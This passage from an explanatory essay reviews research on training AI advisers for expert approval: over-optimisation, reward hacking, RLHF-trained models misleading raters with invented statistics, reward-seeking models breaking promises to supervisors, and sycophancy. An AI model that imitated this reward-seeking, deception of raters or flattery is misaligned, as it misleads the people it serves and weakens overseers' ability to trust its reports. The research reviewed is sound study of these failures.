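| Given the expert's instructions, with no examples | 8% | 39% |
| Marking guides | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer gradings | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
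| Example gradings for each task | About 35%, with about 5,000 gradings | No improvement |
| Fine-tuning on full written gradings | About 80% with 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on written feedback without the scores | About 80%, with 20 times fewer | Not reported |
| Fine-tuning on scores alone | Over-optimised within 200 steps of every update | Not reported |

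For the research plans, the marking guides did no better than giving Haiku the expert's instructions and letting it grade itself. Fine-tuning worked in both settings, but it needed far more data than the conceptual reasoning judge did. Even after a 20-fold reduction, the stories required about 7,500 gradings, which would take a person 1,250 hours at ten minutes each. Starting with a small batch made the imitation worse before it got better, so Ye and Benton recommend a large first batch. Perhaps learning to reproduce another model's long critiques takes more examples than learning to adjust a single digit.

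The fresh feedback was also necessary. Ye and Benton restarted training from the original story-writing model, using imitations saved from different rounds. The imitations from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the one from the first round, which had learned only from the original model's stories, did not. A developer who paid the diplomats for one large batch of ratings and collected no more would have only that first version.

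These results come from two tasks, with only one or two runs of each method. Results varied noticeably even between runs that were identical except for their random starting point. The failure of bare scores is harder to attribute to chance because it happened after every update.

### Why written feedback beat bare scores

The imitation that learned from scores alone had as many gradings as the version that recovered 100%. Each update brought its ratings back into line with the expert's, but they diverged again within a few hundred steps. Using the comments without the scores did no measurable harm.

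A diplomat might give draft B a 3 out of 7 because it omits the option of observers, makes an unsupported claim about shells or has a belligerent tone, and the rating alone doesn't show which. A model that imitates the diplomat's ratings can fit this one, and many others, by tracking a feature that merely tends to accompany good drafts, such as length. An AI trained on that model's scores will then learn to write longer drafts. A written comment about the shells rules out most of the wrong explanations for the rating.

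Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, point out a related problem with judges that write a critique and then choose the better of two answers. A judge that chooses at random is right half the time, so training that rewards correct choices will also reward many bad critiques. They had 60,000 comparisons, but only 12,000 came with critiques written by people. From those, they trained a second model to list the points that a good critique should make, and used it to check the judge's critiques on all 60,000. A correct choice earned a bonus in proportion to

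2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points the critique got right, u the number it missed and e the number it got wrong. A critique that gets three points right, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67.

Compared with rewarding correct choices alone, adding this bonus raised the average score of a judge based on Qwen3-4B from 65.9 to 69.2 across seven benchmarks. For a larger judge, removing the bonus increased the share of correct choices based on an unreliable critique from 17% to 26%. People wrote the expert critiques, so the value of written feedback doesn't depend on the expert being an AI.

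A judge that gives only a score can do well in tests on existing answers but still fail when used to train a model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to copy a larger AI judge. Some gave only a score, while others reasoned first. On existing answers, fine-tuning removed most of the difference in how well the two kinds agreed with the larger judge. But when they trained models against the score-only judges, the models' scores from those judges kept rising while their scores from the larger judge began to fall. The reasoning judges avoided this, provided they had learned from the larger judge's reasoning as well as its scores.

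The conceptual reasoning judge gives only a score, and its team has tested it only on existing critiques. It may therefore be a much more fragile training signal than its low error suggests.

However, models trained against the reasoning judges got high scores from the larger judge by learning to write text that misled it. Ye and Benton's results could have the same problem, because the AI that supplied their feedback also measured the outcome. Recovering 100% of the gap means matching the scores that direct training received from Claude Opus, whether by writing better stories or by finding something else that Opus scores highly.

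### From AI experts to human ones

The number of gradings understates how much time written feedback would take if people provided it. An AI writes a page of criticism in seconds. If a diplomat needed half an hour for each critique, 7,500 of them would take almost two years of full-time work. Scores alone would be quicker to collect, but Ye and Benton's score-only imitation failed even with about 50,000 of them.

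One way to need fewer expert ratings is to show experts only the most informative cases. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, did this at Google for a model that detects ads that violate its policies, such as clickbait. Their method finds pairs of similar ads that the model has labelled differently and sends those to human experts. A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with the experts more after training on 250 to 450 expert labels than after training on about 100,000 labels by crowd workers. On a scale where 0 is chance, its agreement was 0.56 with expert labels and 0.36 with crowd labels on an easier task, and 0.38 and 0.23 on a harder one. A model about half the size gained almost nothing from using expert labels instead. Even the larger model agreed with the experts much less than they agreed with each other, which was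 about 0.8.

Ye and Benton found that two ways of choosing informative stories did no better than picking at random. One selected stories on which the imitation's own grades varied most, and the other selected stories on which it disagreed most with the expert. This is compatible with Krause and Chang's finding, because they changed both who labelled the ads and which ads were labelled, so their gain may have come mostly from using experts.

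It may also be hard to repeat with advice. Krause and Chang report that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when agreement among the experts is above about 0.8. When safety researchers compared proposals, their agreement was only 0.54, even on the pairs that passed every filter.

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two PhD researchers, who each rated 2,000 AI-written research ideas. The team fitted a separate reward model to each person's ratings and used it to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to propose ideas. In blind comparisons with ideas from GPT-4.1, one researcher preferred their own model's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. Choosing at random would produce a combined total of at least 36 out of 60 about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the trained models' ideas were better, even by the researchers' own standards. The two researchers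 also didn't compare their trained models with the original Qwen3-8B, so the results don't show how much their ratings contributed.

Gu and colleagues trained their system on general quality checks as well as on an imitation of a rater's taste. A separate AI judge penalised ideas that were unoriginal, impractical or unfaithful to earlier research. To test whether the judge helped, they used a version of the system that imitated an AI rater. In 69 of 76 pairs, that rater preferred the full system's ideas to those produced by training on its imitated taste alone.

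The study also gives some reason to doubt that AI raters can stand in for experts. Reward models fitted to the two researchers' own ratings predicted 77% and 80% of their preferences between new ideas. A model fitted to the other researcher's ratings did nearly as well, at 75%. Those fitted to three AI raters' scores predicted only 46% to 67%, although they also had a literature review as input, which may explain some of the difference.

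Ye and Benton's expert on research plans may have a similar weakness. On the safety proposals that Baig and colleagues collected, even the best AI model matched the human researchers' choices only 60% of the time. Judging proposals differs from judging plans for a first experiment, but this result is little evidence that an AI model's judgments can represent those of the profession. Claude Opus 4.1, which graded the stories, was also fairly consistent, with scores for the same story typically varying by 4 or 5 points out of 100. Human experts who are less consistent, or who write shorter comments, could be harder to copy.

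### What a good copy inherits

A model trained on an expert's ratings can judge somewhat better than the expert. An expert who is tired or misreads a line makes mistakes that follow no pattern, so the model has little chance of repeating them on new answers. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85 on their benchmark because human ratings are noisy. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the score is the correlation with the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100.

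A model can learn mistakes that follow a pattern. A model trained to imitate comments from the five diplomats with the mistaken briefing would look for the shell shortage in new drafts and agree closely with the diplomats on a held-out test. If training made the AI's advice drift away from the diplomats' view, fresh feedback would bring it back to that view. Unlike a bare score, the comments would at least leave a record that someone with better information could check.

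All of these experiments measured success by agreement with a rater or by a rater's approval, so none of them could have revealed an error like the one about the shells. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that assessing the scientific impact of their ideas would require carrying out the studies. Researchers could test Ye and Benton's research plans the same way, by running some of the experiments that Opus rated highly and some that it rated poorly, and seeing which taught them more.

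## Why would training for experts' approval produce an imitation of wisdom?

An expert's rating depends on the substance of an answer, such as whether its facts are right and its reasons support its recommendation. It also depends on signs of substance, including fluent prose, a confident tone, a show of balance, length, and agreement with what the rater already thinks. These signs are normally useful, because someone who writes clearly and at length about shell stocks has usually looked into them. Training weakens that connection because it makes high-scoring answers more common regardless of why they scored highly. The qualities that are easiest to increase therefore increase the most.

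People do respond to such signs. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* summarises experiments in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that added an empty label for the thing being explained. Their satisfaction often didn't depend on the explanation's accuracy.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) traces the modern wording to Hoskin in 1996, and many of the ideas behind it to Campbell in 1969 and Goodhart in 1975. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the effect across a wide range of training environments.

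### A model with two qualities

Suppose a draft of the ceasefire advice has an amount Q of substance and an amount P of polish, and the diplomats rate it as follows:

rating = Q + 0.5P

The diplomats give substance (Q) twice as much weight as polish (P), so the rating is Q + 0.5P, but polish takes less effort to produce. Substance takes Q²/2 units of effort and polish takes 0.1P²/2, so each extra unit of either takes more effort than the last. Training settles where the rating minus the total effort is highest. Adding substance raises the rating at a rate of 1 and the effort at a rate of Q, so substance increases until Q = 1. For polish the rates are 0.5 and 0.1P, so polish increases until P = 5. The rating rises from 0 to 3.5, and polish supplies 2.5 of those points.

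Polish can also do harm, for example by leading the minister to trust weak advice. If the true value of a draft is Q − 0.3P, training lowers it from 0 to −0.5 while the rating rises. The outcome is much better if any one of three assumptions changes:

| Assumptions | Polish | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Polish costs as much as substance | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
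| Polish is harmless | 5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Raters ignore polish | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Training for approval works well in the last three rows, but a developer who saw only the ratings couldn't tell the first row from the third, and would prefer either of them to the other two. If raters give polish a weight of w instead of 0.5, the true value is 1 − 3w, so training helps as long as w is below a third.

The costs in the model represent how much training it takes to make a quality more common, not labour, since a language model writes a confident sentence as easily as a true one. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what already appears in the language model's drafts. Many drafts sound confident or end with a list of warning signs, but very few contain a correct new insight about the enemy's shells.

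*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses a similar model in which effort is limited, so more effort on polish leaves less for substance. It adapts a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about workers who neglect tasks that are hard to measure. In the ceasefire example, suppose the total effort is 0.5, just enough to reach Q = 1 with no polish. The highest-rated mix is then about 0.53 of substance and 2.7 of polish, so the same effort produces little more than half as much substance as it would without polish.

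Wang and Huang prove that if a score leaves out some of the qualities that matter, optimising for it gives a worse result than the best possible use of the same effort. They conclude that such distortion is inevitable. But training can fall short of the ideal and still be much better than no training, and the proof doesn't show how large the shortfall is. They acknowledge that the distortion shrinks when effort on a measured quality improves an unmeasured one. For example, a model that learns to give reasons because diplomats reward them may therefore make fewer mistakes.

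### Polish can spread without a reward

Even raters who ignore polish can end up increasing it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this using an equation that the biologist George Price developed for natural selection. For a trait that can be read off the answer itself, the equation is:

change in the trait's average level = covariance of ω and s

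Here s is how much of the trait an answer has, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose four drafts are equally likely, and one training step changes their probabilities to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The values of ω are then 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. If the top two drafts happen to be the confident ones, the probability of a confident draft rises from 50% to 70%, even if the diplomats preferred those drafts only for their reasoning.

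Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer from a user. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, it didn't. This shows that a perfectly accurate reward can teach deference. It is a weaker example of a trait spreading by accident, because following suggestions that were right half the time earned more reward than guessing among four options.

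In the ceasefire case, the advice would gain substance as it became more confident, so this is less worrying than a panel that rewards confidence directly. But the minister could no longer tell from a confident tone which advice had solid reasons behind it.

### Over-optimisation

A little polish makes advice easier to read, so it may be more realistic to assume that the harm starts small and grows. Suppose the harm is 0.04P² instead of 0.3P. Suppose also that the developer can choose the training pressure, where 1 is the amount in the example above, and that Q and P both grow in proportion to it.

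| Training pressure | Substance | Polish | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3.50 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 5.25 | −0.75 |

The advice improves until the pressure reaches 0.5. Training past that point, called over-optimisation, makes the advice worse while the rating keeps rising at the same rate.

Researchers have found the same pattern in experiments with reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. As a language model was optimised against one of these imitations, its score from the gold model rose and then fell. The early rise was roughly proportional to the square root of how far the language model had moved from its starting point.

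Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more improvement a developer can get by collecting more comparisons. In their simplified theory, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve, and the average gain can be no greater than:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is how far the model may move from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If K is large and p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by 37%, from about 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

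Their experiments covered the same range of comparisons, with a large gold model and much smaller imitations. The best gold score they reached grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. When they randomly reversed about a third of the preferences, the results still followed this pattern, though slightly less closely. If human ratings behave similarly, a developer with only a few hundred expert comparisons should train gently and stop early.

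These experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so they measure only the errors that a reward model makes in imitating its raters. More comparisons from the diplomats wouldn't reduce the weight they give to polish.

### Why wisdom is especially exposed

Chris Leong applies this worry to wisdom in the prize-winning essay *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*. Leong uses "direct approach" to mean training an AI to be wise using human demonstrations and feedback, most likely with RLHF. Leong rates this approach as powerful and very feasible, but argues that Goodhart's law is a worse problem when the target is wisdom.

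One reason is that people disagree about what wisdom is, and usually can't tell whether advice was wise until they have seen it tested in many situations over a long time. Raters can also build assumptions into a question without noticing. If all five diplomats assume the war will end in negotiations, none of them will mark down a draft for assuming the same. Leong adds that the wording of a question about wisdom is especially likely to reveal what the asker already thinks, which makes flattery easier.

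Raters and the reader can also interpret the same advice differently. Suppose a draft says "accept, but stay vigilant". The diplomats rate it highly because they take "stay vigilant" to mean posting observers, but the minister takes it to mean moving troops up to the line. Training would reward the vague wording because each rater can read something sensible into it.

Leong's other objection is that the direct approach blends the views of many raters. Warren Buffett may give wise advice about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual life, but a mixture of their advice could be foolish. Similarly, if one diplomat on a panel favours generous terms and another favours strict enforcement, the model could learn to recommend generous terms that nobody can enforce. Leong would rather train models to imitate particular wise people. Leong calls the essay's assessments "hot-takes" and reports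 no experiments, so the essay is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides better evidence that late results matter. The study recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas written either by experts or by an AI system. Each spent about 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea. Before the work began, experts rated the AI ideas' likely effectiveness at 6.0 out of 10 and the human ideas' at 4.8. Afterwards, reviewers who saw the results but didn't know who had written the ideas gave the AI ideas 4.1 and the human ideas 4.8.

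Si and colleagues found that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures they compared. The AI ideas' lower final scores were not statistically significant when each idea counted once, and the people carrying them out spent fewer hours on average (94 against 113). The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of current models' ideas. But it does show that experts gave high marks to ideas that later did much worse than they expected, and there is no sign that anyone had trained the system on those experts' ratings. Si and colleagues had to wait months to find this out, and a developer might have to wait years to learn how a truce turned out.

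Humility is also easy to fake, because a model can write "reasonable people disagree" about anything. Scoring rules penalize false humility in forecasts, but not in advice. One way to spot it is to check whether the doubts vary from case to case. An adviser who sounds equally unsure about the enemy's shell stocks and about whether the mountain roads freeze in January doesn't help the minister decide what to check. A diplomat who rates only one draft can't make this comparison.

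### Three different failures

A model trained for approval can give bad advice for at least three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

A model trained for experts' approval can copy their real mistakes, such as the five diplomats' false belief about the shells, which came from their briefing. Another hour to reread the drafts wouldn't change the diplomats' marks. Correcting the marks would take better information or a panelist who hasn't read the briefing.

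Training for experts' approval can reward errors that experts miss through inattention. Suppose a draft says that a similar truce held for two years, when it collapsed after a month. The diplomats rating the draft know this, but they have forty drafts to read and the paragraph sounds right. Training on their ratings would make such paragraphs more common, even if the model did not intend to deceive anyone. Another hour would help here, because the diplomats would lower their marks if they stopped to think.

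A model can also learn to seek the grader's approval for its own sake. Such a model does what it thinks the grader wants, even when the people it works for want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. The diplomats can't detect it from good marks, because a model that correctly predicts their preferences will score as well as one that is trying to help the minister. More reading time wouldn't help either, since the drafts they see may have nothing wrong with them.

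Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on made-up documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. They gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a version from late in the run, the copy taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

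It is unclear how general this result is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. That kind of training therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Neither study trained a model on expert ratings of advice, so the evidence for this failure in the ceasefire case is indirect.

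*Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more varied. A developer who collected ratings from diplomats, doctors and lawyers would be adding variety, and a model could succeed with all of them by working out what each panel wants. Good judgment would also succeed, but only to the extent that each panel recognises it. The two strategies rarely diverge in mathematics, because a sound grader rewards the right answer, but they can diverge much further on questions without an answer key.

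### Do experts see through polish?

A defender of expert ratings can reply that experts are the people least likely to be swayed by polish. Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, and included irrelevant information about the brain in some of the explanations. This information made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and neuroscience students, but not to neuroscience experts. The experts even found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it. In the two-quality model, this amounts to giving polish a weight of zero or less.

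In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the test online with 430 people, ranging from people without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. This is good evidence for the defender, because even a partial reduction in the weight on polish helps. Under the original assumptions, with harm of 0.3P, lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the true value of the trained model's advice from −0.5 to 0.7.

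Another result from the same study weakens the defender's case. People at every level of expertise rated good explanations above bad ones, but the differences were surprisingly small, and Väth and colleagues found no significant evidence that they were larger among experts. The bad explanations merely restated the finding, which a specialist might be expected to notice. So expertise seems to have protected people from one kind of polish without making them detectably better at telling good explanations from bad ones. The sample included only 84 people with a doctorate or higher position in neuroscience or a related field, so the study could have missed a modest advantage.

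The polish in these experiments was also fixed. Nobody revised the sentence about brain scans after seeing which versions the neuroscientists liked, whereas reinforcement learning in effect revises it thousands of times. Experts' resistance to one kind of polish is therefore weak evidence that they would resist the kinds that training produces. Diplomats would probably notice empty jargon about "strategic depth", and training would then favour whatever they didn't notice, such as a well-chosen historical parallel or a recommendation close to what most of them already believed.

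Training for good qualities might also improve behaviour that the experts never rated. If panels reward candour in advice about truces, the model may become more candid about other things. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that training OpenAI's models on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits improved their behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This is evidence that such training teaches more than tricks for pleasing one set of raters. It is weaker evidence against reward-seeking, because a model that had learned to recognise what graders generally want could also do well on many benchmarks.

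Expertise should therefore help most with mistakes that come from ignorance. It helps less with mistakes that a whole profession shares, and can make them worse if specialists all learned the same doctrine. An expert's knowledge helps against inattention only if the expert has time to apply it, as Emery Cooper's recheck of the philosophical critiques showed. A developer who can afford either twenty hurried diplomats or five who check each claim may do better with the five.

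Expert raters offer the least protection against reward-seeking. Better raters make it less harmful during training, because the advice that pleases them is more often good advice. But they don't give the model any reason to care about the minister it advises instead of the panel that rates it, and the better the panel's judgment, the fewer drafts will show which one the model cares about.

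## Has training on approval made models more fluent, confident or flattering without making them better?

Ratings alone can't show whether training on approval has improved a model's answers or only how they sound. Researchers can find out by testing the trained model on questions that have right answers and comparing the answers raters accept with the correct ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models that are now long out of date and human raters. They found that training made people more likely to accept wrong answers, but a later check of their code changed how that result should be interpreted.

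### Wrong answers that people accept

In the first task, LLaMA-2-7B answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Each question had two possible answers, and the model picked one and argued for it. Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers on the freelance site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the second task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. They could run the programs and write their own tests.

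These people judged the models' answers before and after training, but their verdicts weren't the training reward. For the questions, the reward came from a reward model, one version of which was trained on earlier readers' verdicts on similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest official tests, to imitate the students, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

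| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Raters' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier readers' verdicts | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. An error rate of 58.5% on a two-answer question is worse than chance. The raters tried at least as hard with the trained model, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

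The trained models' mistakes were harder to see. Before training, the first model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently, and its invented evidence was more convincing. One reader accepted an answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs now often passed those tests.

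As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

### A judge that couldn't see the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the experiment's training so they could build on it. The resulting model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the model, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage.

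A model in this position can't learn to be right, and its judge can't reward it for being right, so it can earn a higher score only by improving its argument. Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in the version that used general human preferences, gave both models the full passage and switched to the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

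This is the clearest case here of approval training making a model better. The reward still came from a model of human preferences, but honest answers now scored well because the judge could check them against the passage. The new model and a prompt to reason step by step might explain some of the gain. But when Chandna and colleagues kept those changes and removed the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the facts.

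They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human raters. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that the original experiment provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

The flawed version of the experiment is a better guide to the ceasefire, because diplomats judge arguments about shell stocks they can't inspect, just as the reward model judges arguments about a passage it can't see. The AI may also lack information about the size of those stocks. If so, training can make its writing about them more convincing but not more accurate. The corrected experiment is a closer match when the panel judges whether a draft considers the option of observers, because the panel needs only the draft to judge that.

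### Why models stopped hedging

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models without RLHF used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while those with RLHF did the reverse. They then used an open reward model to score the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, phrases such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and expressions of doubt scored −1.86.

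People's choices in the data behind that reward model were much less lopsided. Raters picked texts with expressions of doubt 9% less often than plain texts, and they slightly preferred plain texts to texts that stressed their certainty. If the reward model's scores follow the usual Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful wording corresponds to a predicted 99.7% chance that a rater prefers the plain one. The comparison is rough, because the texts people compared differed in many other ways, but it suggests that a reward model can turn raters' mild dislike of doubt into a near-certain penalty.

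Removing hedges from an AI's answer has much the same effect on readers as adding expressions of certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the start of an AI's answer to a hard trivia question and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements of certainty. When the AI expressed doubt, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time.

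In a longer version of the game, one group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 questions, and another saw five correct answers expressed with doubt. For the remaining 30 questions, the AI's wording matched its accuracy, but the first group made the right choice only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for the second. A minister who has seen an adviser make a few confident errors may likewise keep misreading that adviser after the adviser's wording has become reliable.

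These studies used models from 2023 and earlier, and developers have since had time to respond. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, and found the same penalty for expressing uncertainty. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. When only the correct answer had this phrase, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the phrase.

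The team then removed the part of each reward model's internal representation that distinguished hedged from direct answers. The penalty for hedging shrank considerably, and the models now scored direct wording higher on questions where they could identify the right answer and hedged wording higher where they couldn't. The reward models therefore contained some information about their own reliability, which the general penalty for hedging had masked.

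The reward models in the test differed on length. An older one scored long answers higher, as the usual criticism predicts, but several newer ones penalised them. Their developers had chosen training data to discourage padding, and the models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Training against padding can therefore create a bias towards short answers.

Evidence on confidence expressed as numbers is mixed. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared models before and after preference training and found that their stated confidence shifted from a broad spread to mostly high values, making them more overconfident. But *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports a 2023 finding that models' stated numerical confidence became better calibrated after RLHF, even though the probabilities they assigned to words became worse calibrated. Higher confidence is a fault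 only if accuracy doesn't match it, so both results can hold for different models and questions, and they don't support a general rule that approval training harms calibration.

Whatever the cause, recent models' wording is still a poor guide to their errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but wording scored only 0.56 at distinguishing right from wrong answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

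The models also rarely said when they were guessing what a question meant. When a question left out what it referred to, they stated an assumption or noted the missing context in only 27 of 471 attempted answers. If a minister asked whether "the truce" would hold without saying which of two proposals they meant, a model like these would probably pick one without mentioning it. The study doesn't compare models before and after approval training, so it doesn't show what caused the problem.

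### Agreeing with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the standard early study of flattery, tested five AI assistants, all trained partly on human feedback. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower accuracy by as much as 27%.

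To see whether human ratings encouraged flattery, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies in which crowd workers had already chosen the better one. They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's views, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the workers' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen, other things being equal.

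The team next collected 266 common misconceptions and compared replies to a user who believed one of them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because a bare correction doesn't tell the user why they were wrong, and the persuasive reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

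Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies reduced two kinds of sycophancy. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be the only cause.

A much larger analysis has since weakened the idea that raters simply like to be agreed with. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. They used an AI grader to record how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, across three sets of human preferences, including the crowd workers' data that Sharma and colleagues used.

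| Who compared the replies | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or personal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers imagining that they had written the request (Anthropic's data) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

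Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of that preference was for agreement with users who were right. The main exception was Chatbot Arena, where people favoured validation most strongly when the user's moral or personal claim was invalid. Those voters were judging replies to their own messages, so they may have rewarded replies that took their side.

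This is fairly good news for a panel of diplomats, who would be rating advice written for somebody else. But the three projects differed in many other ways, including the questions people asked, so the figures don't isolate the effect of being the person contradicted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that data full of valid claims from users could teach a model to associate agreement with reward, even if every rater chose well. The model could then agree with users who are wrong.

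Training with AI judges may also make models more flattering. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified appealing values that could lead a judge to reward agreement, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They wrote marking guides that either emphasised or suppressed each value and used them to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. After 1,000 steps, emphasising a value produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it. The effect is small, and the team had chosen these values because they seemed likely to produce it, whereas values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Still, a developer who turns diplomats' comments into a marking guide should be careful with criteria like "respects the minister's concerns".

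Some flattery arises after training, from what a model is told about the user. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. An AI told that the minister has always favoured a hard line might therefore give worse advice than the same AI answering the panel's anonymous test questions.

### The GPT-4o update

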